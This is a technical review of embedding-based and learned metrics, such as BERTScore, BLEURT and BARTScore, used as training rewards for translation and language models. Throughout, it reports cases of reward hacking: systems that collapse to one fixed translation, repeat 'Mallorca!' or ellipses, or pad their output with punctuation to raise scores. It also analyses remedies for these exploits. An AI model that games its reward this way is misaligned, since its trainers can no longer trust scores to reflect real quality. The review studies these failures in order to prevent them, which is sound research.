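On the German validation set, BERTScore peaked near step 1,200, during the second pass through the data, and fell back to its starting level by the fourth. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. In a typical case of reward hacking, BERTScore would have kept rising while the translations got worse. However, the validation score is computed on finished translations, while the training loss uses blended vectors. The loss may have kept improving as the finished translations declined, but the paper has no training curve to show whether it did.

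The training procedure also protects against repetition. At every position, the system receives the preceding words of the reference, not its own output. Suppose the reference is "the cat sat down." and the system predicts "the" for both of the first two positions. If it were continuing its own output, its next prediction would follow "the the", which could make a third "the" more likely. In training, the next prediction follows "the cat", so one repeat can't lead to another. The reference also fixes the number of positions, so the system can't pad its output with extra tokens.

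BERT still processes all the predictions together, so a repeated word can affect the loss. But during training the system never has to continue a text that already contains its own repeats, so it doesn't learn to recover from them. At test time it does generate each word from its own earlier output. The appendix prints translations of four sentences by three versions of the system, and none of the twelve has a word or punctuation mark twice in a row. However, these examples illustrate the method's strengths, and the paper doesn't measure repetition.

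One example shows that differences in BERTScore can be small. The original system mistranslated "part of national statistics" as "part of the world record" and scored 72.10. The retrained system got this phrase right and scored 72.36, only 0.26 points more. It also replaced the exact wording "a decade or two" with a paraphrase, which probably reduced its gain.

### Stronger tests of BERTScore in translation

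Nakatani, Kajiwara and Ninomiya compared eight rewards for German-to-English translation in *Comparing BERT-based Reward Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (Workshop on Asian Translation, 2022). They trained the system with REINFORCE, so it learned from its own output. Cross-entropy had a weight of 0.3 in the loss, and each run stopped when its own reward no longer improved on the validation set. The table shows four of the rewards and how well each correlated with human ratings in a separate test.

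| Reward | BLEU of the trained system | BERTScore of the trained system | Reward's correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 33.73 | 58.47 | |
| BLEU | 34.26 | 58.01 | 0.471 |
| BERTScore | 33.96 | 58.80 | 0.759 |
| BLEURT | 33.85 | 58.92 | 0.856 |
| STS BERT | 34.09 | 59.10 | 0.606 |

BLEURT is a version of BERT trained to predict human ratings of translations, and STS BERT is a version trained to predict how similar people find two sentences. BERTScore uses a pretrained model without further training. Training the translation system on BERTScore improved its results on all eight metrics, so it can't have collapsed into repeating function words. Nakatani and colleagues don't include sample translations or report a repetition rate.

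The table also suggests that training didn't optimize BERTScore very hard. The systems trained on BLEURT and STS BERT reached a higher BERTScore than the one trained on BERTScore itself, so that system stopped well short of the highest score it could have reached. It may never have come close to producing outputs that exploit the metric.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, removed one of the safeguards by training without cross-entropy in their main experiments. They used minimum risk training with twelve candidates per sentence to train systems on six metrics in six translation directions, and tracked how the other metrics changed.

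When translation systems were trained to maximize BERTScore, they reached their best validation score within 50 to 300 steps, at most 0.88% above the starting value. The change in BLEU ranged from a 1.84% drop to a 0.70% gain. Frequent repetition would have lowered BLEU much more, although a few stray commas might not have changed it noticeably. The same procedure exposed severe flaws in two other metrics, which makes BERTScore's stability more informative.

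Still, the twelve candidates came from beam search, which looks for the most probable translations, so they may never have included a string of full stops.

### Translations that score well whatever the source

The collapse was worst with BLEURT and BARTScore. Yan and colleagues trained an English-to-German system on BLEURT, and it gave the same translation for 689 of 3,003 test sentences and an almost identical one for another 386. Both were garbled German praise for a hotel's location and staff. BLEURT scored this text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the reference "a". During training, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The training data for translation contains many similar hotel reviews, so the system could easily produce such sentences, and BLEURT did not penalise them.

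BARTScore, which is not trained on human ratings, uses the probability that BART, a text-generating model, assigns to one text given another. A German-to-English system trained on it produced the same string of repeated "Mallorca!" for 141 test sentences and a slightly different string for 137 others. When Yan and colleagues rewarded only the probability of the reference given the output, the system found endings it could append to a correct translation without lowering the score. The researchers suggest that a metric based on probabilities favours text that is easy to generate. GPT-2 has a similar weakness, since it tends to assign a phrase higher probability the more often the phrase is repeated.

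So a reward can fail badly even if it was not trained on human ratings. BERTScore may have held up because it matches the output's tokens with those of the reference, so a fixed sentence would match most references poorly. Averaging BLEURT and BERTScore supports this explanation, since it raised the entropy of the output sentences from 6.58 to 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so practically no two were alike. Here an embedding metric stabilised a trained one, whereas Schmidt and Hofmann had needed BLEU to stabilise an embedding reward. Combining BLEURT with COMET, another trained metric, restored the entropy just as well, so token matching isn't the only remedy.

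Training on BLEURT doesn't always cause a collapse. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, used it to train systems that translate four languages into English. Human judges compared translations from three of the languages. For coverage of the content, they preferred the translations produced after BLEURT training in 23% of cases and the earlier ones in 17%, with ties in the rest. Shu and colleagues conclude that the system hadn't simply learned to exploit the metric, even though BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75 for Japanese. Yan and colleagues also found BLEURT fairly stable for translation into English and saw large drops in BLEU only for translation out of it.

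### Repetition under trained metrics

Repetition in unusual inputs may not show up in a stable average. Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English system on a smaller version of BLEURT and separately examined translations of source sentences longer than 180 tokens. Translations in which over 40% of the three-token sequences were repeats scored 42.7 on average, compared with 42.3 for those with less than 20%, so the reward did not discourage repetition. These long translations became more repetitive as BLEURT rose during training.

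Pang and colleagues attribute this to BLEURT's training data. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations were that repetitive, so BLEURT had almost no examples from which to learn that people dislike them. One translation they print, with 39.7% repeated sequences, ends in a loop of "and", "you know", commas and stray quotation marks, much like the function words and punctuation in the 2020 experiment. Training also included a penalty for moving away from the original system (a KL penalty), but repetition remained a problem even when this penalty was large.

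Larger models trained on learned rewards have the same difficulty. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes repetitive outputs in the later stages of reinforcement learning, which can cause training to collapse. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows a Chinese translation that appears twice, with a heading between the copies. MetricX, a trained metric whose scores run from −25 to 0, gave it −2.91. The metric failed to penalise the repetition, just as an average of word vectors can't distinguish a doubled sentence from a single one.

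The failure most similar to the 2020 one came from a reward that scores every token separately. Pang and colleagues trained a model on Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors, then used its estimate of whether each token was correct as the reward. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of errors, so the reward model gave ellipses nearly the maximum score. By the end of training, more than three quarters of the sampled translations contained an ellipsis. BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before training with this reward.

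The system overused punctuation here because of a pattern in the ratings, and this did not require tight clusters of embeddings. When the team repeated the experiment with a newly trained reward model, the system instead overused "conduct", a rare word that the experts had marked as correct about 95% of the time. It began to write, for example, that countries "conduct the evidence" of a virus.

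## Embedding rewards for large language models in 2025 and 2026

Several teams trained large pretrained models on embedding rewards in 2025 and 2026, and none of their main results shows a model that repeats function words or punctuation. In one project, repetition became common under a reward based on answers to questions, but a model trained on BERTScore showed none. The evidence is limited because most of the teams measured overall quality, not repetition.

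The teams used two training methods. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also used for translation, compares several outputs for the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, by minimising

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\Big]\Big)$$

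Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the policy must stay to the copy. The loss falls when the preferred output becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. GRPO usually restrains the policy in a similar way, with a KL penalty.

### BERTScore as the only reward

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They fed a short text into a language model, took one internal vector from its last token, and trained a second model to reconstruct the text from that vector alone. After supervised training, the second model wrote eight candidate texts for each vector. For the BERTScore experiment, they used the candidate with the highest $F_1$ against the original text as the preferred output and the one with the lowest as the rejected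 output. They computed BERTScore with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, without idf weighting.

They also measured repetition, counting an output as collapsed if at least half of its four-token sequences repeat earlier ones, with punctuation marks counted as tokens. A separate measure counts outputs that are identical for different inputs. They tested how much information the reconstructions preserve by having a language model answer one question about the gist and one about a detail using only the reconstruction. A judge model then scored the answers against the original text. The table compares three rewards, each used for one round of DPO and tested on 1,560 texts.

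| Reward used to choose pairs | BERTScore | Gist | Detail | Collapsed outputs | Identical outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Gist score | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Detail score | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Training on BERTScore removed the few collapsed outputs there were, partly because a filter let a collapsed candidate be the rejected output in a pair but never the preferred one. The filter can't fully explain the result, because the gist and detail runs also used it and became more repetitive.

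BERTScore didn't rise, so the model evidently hadn't learned to exploit it. This makes the experiment a weak test of what happens under strong optimisation. The DPO loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the preferred and rejected outputs, so it can fall even when both become less likely. Lowering it doesn't guarantee that the model will write more texts like the preferred ones.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that BERTScore alone is not a reliable signal of whether a text preserves the information in the source. The failure to improve supports this, but the drops of 0.007 in gist and 0.003 in detail mean little. When the team repeated their main setup with five random seeds, the gains in these two scores had larger standard deviations, 0.010 and 0.009.

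The collapse measure would also miss mild padding. If five extra full stops followed a 25-token sentence, only 2 of the output's 27 four-token sequences (7%) would be repeats. The measure also only applies to outputs with at least eight four-token sequences, so it would catch an output of eleven full stops but not one of ten.

Heavy repetition appeared in the main experiments, which combined the gist and detail scores with a reward for recovering names and numbers. Over four rounds of DPO, the share of collapsed outputs from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 0.3% to 55.5%, while its gist score rose from 0.438 to 0.572. One patient summary reconstructed by a Llama model contains "painless symptoms, fever, and symptoms consistent with symptoms of". The judge sees the answer to the question but not the reconstruction, so repetition is not penalized as long as the answer is right.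 Large pretrained models can therefore still learn to repeat themselves if the reward does not penalize repetition. The team ran only one round with BERTScore, so it is unknown whether repetition would have appeared in later rounds.

### Why a narrow range of scores is a weak signal

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train chat models to write long answers. They argue that BERTScore and ROUGE give similar scores to clearly better and clearly worse answers. Their alternative is PrefBERT, a small model trained on 19,000 rated answers. It takes the reference and the answer together as input and predicts a quality rating.

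Long answers should produce a narrow range of scores. The references in this project average 185 words, so a factual error changes only a few of the similarities being averaged. Function words and punctuation probably match well regardless of the answer's content.

GRPO partly hides the problem by dividing by the standard deviation, but this scales up irrelevant differences as well. Suppose that a better answer gains 0.02 in BERTScore, while wording and length shift each score at random with a standard deviation of 0.02. The random part of the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of

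$$\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 0.028$$

If these shifts follow a normal distribution, the better answer scores higher only about 76% of the time. In the other 24% of cases, the update reinforces the worse answer just as strongly. If better quality raised the reward by 0.2 instead, with the same random shifts, the better answer would almost always score higher.

Consistent errors, unlike random ones, don't average out over many prompts. If a habit such as adding full stops raised the score by 0.01 every time, that would be half the gain from a real improvement in this example, and the policy could learn it steadily. A narrow range of scores therefore makes it easier for small quirks in the embeddings to influence training. This follows from the arithmetic, but Li and colleagues did not test it with punctuation.

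DPO pairs have the same weakness, since a small difference in score is enough to decide which output is preferred. Both methods only compare outputs for the same input. Zhao and colleagues found that 90% of their 240,000 training candidates had BERTScores between 0.10 and 0.85 after baseline rescaling (a linear stretch of the scale), but those candidates came from many different source texts, so this wide range doesn't show how much scores vary among outputs for the same input.

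### BERTScore and BLEU in chat models

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. The BERTScore reward lowered the ratings of both models. Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with human preferences, and the results suggested that word counting could still be useful. They got a much better result from GRPO with BLEU as the reward, measured by the average score on four instruction-following benchmarks. Yapei Chang is an author of both papers.

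The first two rows of the table are from the PrefBERT project and the last two are from *BLEUBERI*. The last column is for PrefBERT in the first two rows and for an eight-billion-parameter reward model in the last two.

| Starting model | Before | Supervised training on references | Reward for similarity to references | Reward from a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.59 | 2.59 | 3.49 (BERTScore) | 3.98 |
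| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3.21 | 2.57 | 2.47 (BERTScore) | 3.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 (BLEU) | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 (BLEU) | 36.2 |

Chang and colleagues also report that BERTScore can perform comparably to BLEU as a reward in their setup, and Li and colleagues found that ROUGE-L, which counts words, lowered the ratings too (to 3.37 and 2.62). It would therefore be too simple to conclude that BLEU is a good reward and BERTScore a bad one.

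The starting models and references are a more likely explanation. The Instruct models had already learned to write good answers, whereas the other two had only general pretraining. Some of the references in the PrefBERT project were Reddit answers or the output of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, so a policy that became more like them could easily get worse. Supervised training on the references moved every model in the table in the same direction as the similarity reward did, which supports this explanation.

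Chang and colleagues also found that BLEU's agreement with human preferences depends on the quality of the references. BLEU agreed in over 72% of cases when a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reference, but in only 60.9% when a Qwen model with half a billion parameters did.

On the Reddit questions, the share of the smaller Instruct model's answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or higher dropped from 49% to 1% after training on BERTScore. The drop is large enough to suggest a collapse, but supervised training also lowered the share to 3%, so close imitation of the references could account for almost all of the drop. The ratings alone can't rule out that repetition also played a part.

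Chang and colleagues found less repetition after training with BLEU than after supervised training, as expected from BLEU's clipping. Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as that of the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%.

Their models did pick up the habit of starting many answers with the same word. After training on BLEU, the 3B model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain this word. With the trained reward model, 70.6% of answers began with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified slight tendencies from pretraining, because BLEU could hardly have rewarded a word that the references rarely use. The frequency of a pattern after training therefore does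 not prove that the reward favours it. The same caution applies to the full stops and stop words seen in 2020, which were also among the tokens the policy was most likely to sample.

### BERTScore as one of several rewards

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, trained a model to speak as a film character after watching a clip. The model describes the scene, reasons about it, and then gives a short spoken reply. The GRPO training uses four rewards. The first checks the format, and the second measures how well the description matches the video. The third measures how much the description and reasoning raise the probability of the real next line under a frozen model. The fourth is the BERTScore $F_1$ between the reply and the real line, computed with DeBERTa without idf weighting or baseline rescaling.

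The BERTScore reward covers only the reply, so padding the description or the reasoning can't raise it. The team converts each reward to standard deviations from the group's mean before adding the rewards together. This keeps BERTScore's narrow range from reducing its influence, but again enlarges any noise in the score.

Wang and colleagues report no repetition. Their AI judge gave the new model's replies 74.78 out of 100 for naturalness, compared with 72.08 for the supervised model's. Five people familiar with the films also rated replies to 300 test samples. They found the new model's reply more natural than the supervised model's in 40% of cases and less natural in 28%. Frequent stray commas or repeated words would probably have reversed this result.

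The ablations are less informative about BERTScore itself, because every version includes it. The table gives the average of the AI judge's ratings for visual grounding, fit with the character and naturalness.

| Version | BERTScore's share of the total weight | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | none | 69.79 |
| All four rewards | 28% | 73.13 |
| Without the video-matching reward | 36% | 72.44 |
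| Without the reasoning reward | 36% | 69.90 |
| BERTScore weight of 1.2, others 1.0 | 29% | 70.26 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the low rating in the last row to too much emphasis on superficial similarity to the real line. This is doubtful because BERTScore had a larger share of the weight in the third row, yet the model lost less than a point there. The main results come from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

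One version of the video-matching reward would permit repetition more readily than BERTScore. It uses CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. Each sentence of the description is scored by its average cosine similarity with the best-matching fifth of the video frames, and the reward is the mean of these scores. If three sentences score 0.30, 0.24 and 0.18 (invented figures), the reward is 0.24. Replacing the second and third sentences with copies of the first would raise it to 0.30, since the formula doesn't require the description to cover the whole scene. Wang and colleagues found that this version worked slightly worse than one that embeds the whole description at once (72.37 compared with 73.13). They suspect that averaging dilutes brief but important moments in the video.

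### Comparing sets of sentences

In *SDR* (2026), Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues compare whole sentences to train models that write chest X-ray reports. Such a report consists largely of separate findings in no necessary order, so they treat each of its two sections as a set of sentences. A frozen model embeds every sentence on its own. With unit vectors $\mathbf{y}_1, \dots, \mathbf{y}_n$ for the generated sentences and $\mathbf{z}_1, \dots, \mathbf{z}_m$ for those of the reference, the Chamfer distance is

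$$D = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min_i d(\mathbf{y}_j, \mathbf{z}_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_j d(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{y}_j)\Big), \qquad d(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{1 - \mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{v}}{2}$$

The reward for a section is $1 - D$. If $P$ and $R$ are precision and recall as in BERTScore, but for sentences instead of tokens, this equals

$$1 - D = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{P + R}{4}$$

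The reward therefore has a recall term, but it uses the ordinary average of precision and recall, which penalises an imbalance less than $F_1$ does. Suppose a reference has five sentences and the output repeats one of them five times. Precision is 1. If the other four reference sentences have a similarity of 0.25 with the repeated one, recall is 0.4. The reward is 0.85, the same as for a varied report with precision and recall both at 0.7. $F_1$ would be 0.57 for the repetitive output and 0.70 for the varied report.

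Repetition can also raise the reward of a report that already covers the reference. Suppose a report has three sentences at distances of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 from their nearest reference sentences, an average of 0.15, and the average distance from each reference sentence to its nearest report sentence is also 0.15. The reward is 0.85. Adding three copies of the closest sentence lowers the first average to 0.10 and leaves the second unchanged, so the reward rises to 0.875. The reward can't exceed 0.90, however many copies the model adds.

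Unlike in BERTScore, context does not protect against repetition here, because the encoder processes each sentence separately and gives a repeated sentence exactly the same vector as the first copy. If the program drops exact duplicates, as the word "set" implies, an exact copy adds no reward, but a slightly reworded copy still would.

The team also tested the Hausdorff distance, which replaces both averages with the single worst match in either direction. With this distance, the report that repeats one sentence five times scores 0.625, because four findings are missing. A varied report in which every sentence has a similarity of 0.7 with its best match scores 0.85. Repeating a sentence does not change this reward.

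Gulluk and colleagues trained three models with two to four billion parameters, first with supervision and then with GRPO. The table shows scores for the findings section, averaged over the three models. RadGraph F1 compares the clinical facts in two reports, and CheXbert F1 compares the conditions they mention.

| Dataset and reward | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXGradient, format only | 0.332 | 0.239 | 0.692 |
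| ReXGradient, format and Chamfer | 0.353 | 0.254 | 0.718 |
| ReXGradient, format and Hausdorff | 0.335 | 0.247 | 0.699 |
| MIMIC-CXR, format only | 0.316 | 0.203 | 0.500 |
| MIMIC-CXR, format and Chamfer | 0.333 | 0.218 | 0.498 |
| MIMIC-CXR, format and Hausdorff | 0.336 | 0.219 | 0.515 |

These metrics could miss repeated findings, but ROUGE-L should fall if repeated sentences lengthen a report without matching more of the reference. For the larger Qwen model on ReXGradient, ROUGE-L was 0.341 after Chamfer training and 0.301 after training on the format alone, so the Chamfer-trained model is unlikely to repeat whole sentences often.

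The same model seems to have lost nearly all variety between samples. In a separate experiment, the team drew several reports per X-ray and selected one by its distance to the training reports. The best selection method raised the scores of the model trained on format alone by 5.0% to 14.8%, depending on the metric. After Chamfer training, the gain was at most 0.5%, presumably because the reports for each X-ray were almost identical. Losing variety is less harmful here than in open-ended writing, since a doctor needs only one report per image. But it leaves GRPO with tiny reward differences to scale up, which Garcia-Estrada and colleagues blamed for the collapse of their Tibetan translations.

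## Remedies aimed at frequent or repeated tokens

An earlier project on chest X-ray reports measured repetition directly and found more of it after training on an embedding reward. Nicolson, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Auxiliary Patient Data on Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, then removed it with a small extra term in the reward. They work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Other remedies change how much frequent tokens count, how the metric matches tokens, or how far the policy can move during training. Most of the evidence on these comes from evaluating finished texts, where heavy repetition is rare. (BLEU, cross-entropy training and length penalties can also limit repetition, but they don't target frequent or repeated tokens specifically.)

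### Rewarding distinct sequences

The CSIRO model reads X-ray images along with data such as the patient's medicines. It writes a findings section and a shorter impression section, which summarises the main findings. After cross-entropy training, the team used self-critical training with two rewards. They gave equal weight to BERTScore and to the cosine similarity between whole reports under CXR-BERT, a model trained on medical text.

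Their measure of repetition is the absence of repeated n-grams, or ARN. If a report contains $M$ sequences of three tokens, of which $U$ are different, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{ARN} = \frac{U}{M}$$

The table shows the results for the findings sections of 958 exams, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| Training | ARN | BERTScore | BLEU | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 98.5 | 29.4 | 5.8 | 25.1 |
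| Embedding rewards | 93.5 | 37.2 | 8.7 | 30.4 |
| Embedding rewards for each section separately | 94.6 | 37.5 | 8.4 | 30.1 |
| The same, with ARN in the reward | 99.3 | 37.3 | 7.6 | 30.2 |

Training on embeddings raised the share of repeated sequences from 1.5% to 6.5%, a higher share than in any of the ten earlier systems compared. The impression sections had almost no repetition, with an ARN above 99 throughout. Nicolson and colleagues don't say which sequences the model repeated, so they may have been clinical phrases rather than strings of function words.

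In the last row, ARN had a weight of 0.1 and the two embedding rewards had 0.45 each. Repetition fell from 5.4% to 0.7%, while BERTScore fell by only 0.2 points, so the repeats contributed very little to the embedding rewards. Raising ARN from 0.946 to 0.993 adds about 0.005 to the total reward, which was apparently enough to make the policy drop the repeats. BLEU fell by 0.8 points, the largest relative drop in the table.

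Of the two embedding rewards, CXR-BERT is the more likely cause of the repetition. Nicolson, Dowling and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-ray Report Generation*, trained an earlier system on CXR-BERT similarity alone and noticed moderately more repetition in some runs. They thought the repetition had probably lowered the reports' BERTScore. If so, the BERTScore reward may have limited repetition in the later system, but the team never trained that system on either reward alone.

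### What repetition penalties miss

Ding and Soricut (2017), in *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, used a simpler penalty, subtracting 1 from the reward whenever a token was the same as the one before it. Without the penalty, their headline generator, trained on a ROUGE reward, occasionally repeated a word, as in "US R&B singer Marie Marie Marie Marie". With it, the headline continued with "Marie Christina has".

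Ding and Soricut also applied the penalty, multiplied by 10,000, when they generated the test headlines. This practically forbids the same token twice in a row, so the example doesn't show that the model had learned to avoid repeats. They report no repetition rate with or without the penalty.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, using rewards that don't involve embeddings. They subtracted 0.3 from the reward when fewer than 30% of an answer's tokens were distinct. The deduction is the same whether 29% or 1% of the tokens are distinct, and it is small compared with the 3 points that one version of the reward gave for refusing a risky request. A separate penalty of 0.01 per word also subtracts 0.3 for thirty extra words.

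The table applies the three measures to four outputs. The first column counts how often a token follows an identical one.

| Output | Immediate repeats | Share of distinct tokens | ARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten full stops | 9 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| "the , the , the , the ," | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| "the the . . ." | 3 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| "the , cat , sat , down , ." | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The 2017 penalty does not detect the alternating "the" and comma. Neither the 2026 penalty nor ARN detects "the the . . .", and none of the three would detect a comma after every word. The 2017 penalty would also apply to an ellipsis written as three full stops, which is normal in a novel.

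A penalty must also outweigh what the policy gains from repetition. In the invented example for the BERT-gram reward, ten full stops scored 0.74 and a normal sentence 0.39. With ARN added at a weight of 0.1, the full stops still score higher, at 0.68 against 0.45. The normal sentence would score higher only if ARN's weight were above about 0.29. Even then, the policy could avoid the penalty by varying its filler. Five different tokens can form 125 three-token sequences, enough for a 127-token output that never repeats one.

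### Giving frequent tokens less weight

BERTScore's optional idf weighting discounts tokens that appear in many references. If all of 1,000 references contain a full stop, half contain "the", and each content word appears in only one, the weights are 0 for the full stop, 0.69 for "the" and 6.91 for each content word.

The earlier example compared the junk output "the the . . ." with the reference "the cat sat down ." Each "the" matched at 0.9 and each full stop at 0.95, while the three content words in the reference found nothing better than 0.4. With idf weights, recall becomes

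$$R_{\text{idf}} = \frac{0.69 \times 0.9 + 3 \times 6.91 \times 0.4}{0.69 + 3 \times 6.91} \approx 0.42$$

| Output and weighting | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the the . . .", equal weights | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| "the the . . .", idf weights | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Paraphrase, either weighting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Precision barely changes, because the formula divides by the total weight of the output's tokens. The full stops no longer count, and the two remaining tokens both match at 0.9. A reward based on precision alone would still score the junk above the paraphrase. So would the BERT-gram reward, because giving all ten full stops a lower weight doesn't change their average. (With a weight of exactly zero, the formula would divide zero by zero.) Idf weighting can therefore lower the score of an output made entirely of frequent tokens only if the reward includes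 recall.

Idf weighting is more useful against filler in an otherwise good output. Appending five full stops to the paraphrase raised the unweighted $F_1$ from 0.80 to 0.85. With idf weights, the added full stops have no effect unless they change the vectors of other tokens. Five extra copies of "the", each matching with a similarity of 0.9, would raise $F_1$ to 0.83 without idf weights and to 0.81 with them.

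Dividing by the number of tokens instead of their total weight would give ten full stops a score of zero, but it would also favour rare words. With the credits from the BERT-gram example, a content word would get 2.1 (6.91 × 0.30) and "the" would get 0.5 (0.69 × 0.74). A policy might then repeat nouns instead.

Zhang and colleagues tested idf weighting only in evaluation. For image captions, it raised the correlation between recall and human judgement from 0.888 to 0.917, which they interpret as a sign that people care more about content words. For individual translations, the correlation of $F_1$ with human judgement rose in five of fourteen language directions, fell in eight and stayed the same in one, with no change above 0.01. They left the weighting out of their remaining experiments.

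These results provide little evidence about whether idf weighting helps in training. Li and colleagues avoided it partly because the usual procedure computes the weights from the test set, but a team could use the training references instead. The activation-verbalisation and role-playing projects of 2026 also trained on BERTScore without idf weighting, so they provide no evidence about its effect.

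One variant computes the idf weights for generated tokens from the generated texts. If a policy began to put the same rare word in every output, the word's weight would fall towards zero. But idf counts how many texts contain a token, so repeating the token within a text does not change its weight. Zhang and colleagues found that this variant had no stable effect on agreement with human ratings.

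### Leaving tokens out of the match

A stricter option is to give some tokens no weight. MoverScore, another embedding metric from 2019, does this for punctuation. According to Zhang and colleagues, who examined its code, it also ignores every piece of a word except the first.

They added this rule to BERTScore and measured how well the scores matched human ratings of translations from seven languages into English. The correlation rose by at most 0.014 for German, Russian, Turkish and Chinese, and fell by up to 0.026 for Czech, Finnish and Latvian. This test also included no training.

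If the reward leaves out punctuation, extra full stops no longer raise it directly. They don't lower it directly either, so training puts little pressure on a policy that already adds them to stop. An output consisting only of punctuation would have no tokens left to score and would need a special rule. The policy could also switch to other tokens that match easily, such as "the" or "said".

Leaving out stop words as well is riskier, because some of them change a sentence's meaning. "There is no pneumothorax" and "There is a pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) differ only in "no" and "a", which many stop-word lists include. The reward would then compare only the vectors for "pneumothorax", so it would depend on how much the negation changes that word's vector. BERT still reads the whole sentence, so the two vectors would differ, but perhaps not by much.

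BERTScore handles negation poorly even when it scores every token. Zhang and colleagues give the reference "A majority of Republicans don't see Trump's temperament as a problem" and a garbled translation in which the majority "see Trump's temperament is not a problem". Among 560 translations, BERTScore ranked this one 34th for similarity to its reference, while human raters ranked it 290th. Removing stop words and punctuation would leave almost the same content words in both sentences, so there would be even less basis for penalising the bad grammar.

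Removing dominant directions from the embeddings, as Rajaee and Pilehvar did, would keep negation and grammar in the score, but none of the studies described here tested this in a reward.

### Letting each reference token match only once

Unlike BERTScore's greedy matching, one-to-one matching uses up a reference token once something has matched it. It looks for the pairing with the highest total similarity. In "the the . . .", one "the" and one full stop get their good matches. The other three tokens have to pair with "cat", "sat" and "down", at 0.4 at best:

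$$\frac{0.9 + 0.95 + 3 \times 0.4}{5} = 0.61$$

The paraphrase scores 0.80 if its tokens pair up in the obvious way. For texts of equal length, the one-to-one score cannot exceed precision or recall, because a token's partner cannot be more similar to it than its best match is.

Texts of different lengths need fractional matches. MoverScore uses word mover's distance, which treats each text as a fixed total amount spread over its tokens and finds the cheapest way to move one text's amounts onto the other's. Suppose five full stops follow the five-token paraphrase. Each of the ten tokens then holds a tenth of the total, and each reference token has room for a fifth. The reference's full stop has room for only two of the six full stops, so the other four must go to the remaining words. If those matches score 0.4, the result in terms of similarity is

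$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.67$$

The padding that raised $F_1$ to 0.85 now lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.67. This protection disappears when tokens are weighted by idf, as in the full MoverScore, because a full stop with a weight of zero takes no share of the total weight from other tokens and so doesn't lower the score.

Zhang and colleagues compared word mover's distance with greedy matching on translations from the same seven languages. Without other changes, greedy matching agreed better with human ratings for all seven. When all of the MoverScore techniques were added to both, greedy matching was better for five languages and word mover's distance for Turkish and Chinese, with no difference above 0.01. Their conclusion that word mover's distance isn't clearly better is reasonable for evaluation, but the main advantage of one-to-one matching can't show up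 in translations with little repetition. They did not use word mover's distance as a training reward.

One-to-one matching still permits as many copies of a word as the reference contains. If a long report has fifteen full stops and ten instances of "the", an output can include just as many, even in the wrong places. One-to-one matching would also be hard to combine with BERT-grams. Even if a sentence could use each centre only once, the full stop has up to 100 centres and the outputs in the 2020 experiment averaged about eight tokens, so the limit might not prevent repetition.

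### Rescaling the score

Baseline rescaling stretches BERTScore's narrow range. Zhang and colleagues paired one million random sentences with unrelated ones and used their average score $b$ as the new zero:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - b}{1 - b}$$

Zhang and colleagues' results for a German-to-English system imply that $b$ is about 0.83, since rescaling changes an $F_1$ of 0.943 to 0.664. The rescaling is linear, so it preserves the order of any two outputs, and they intended it only to make scores easier to read. Padding that raised BERTScore before rescaling therefore still raises it.

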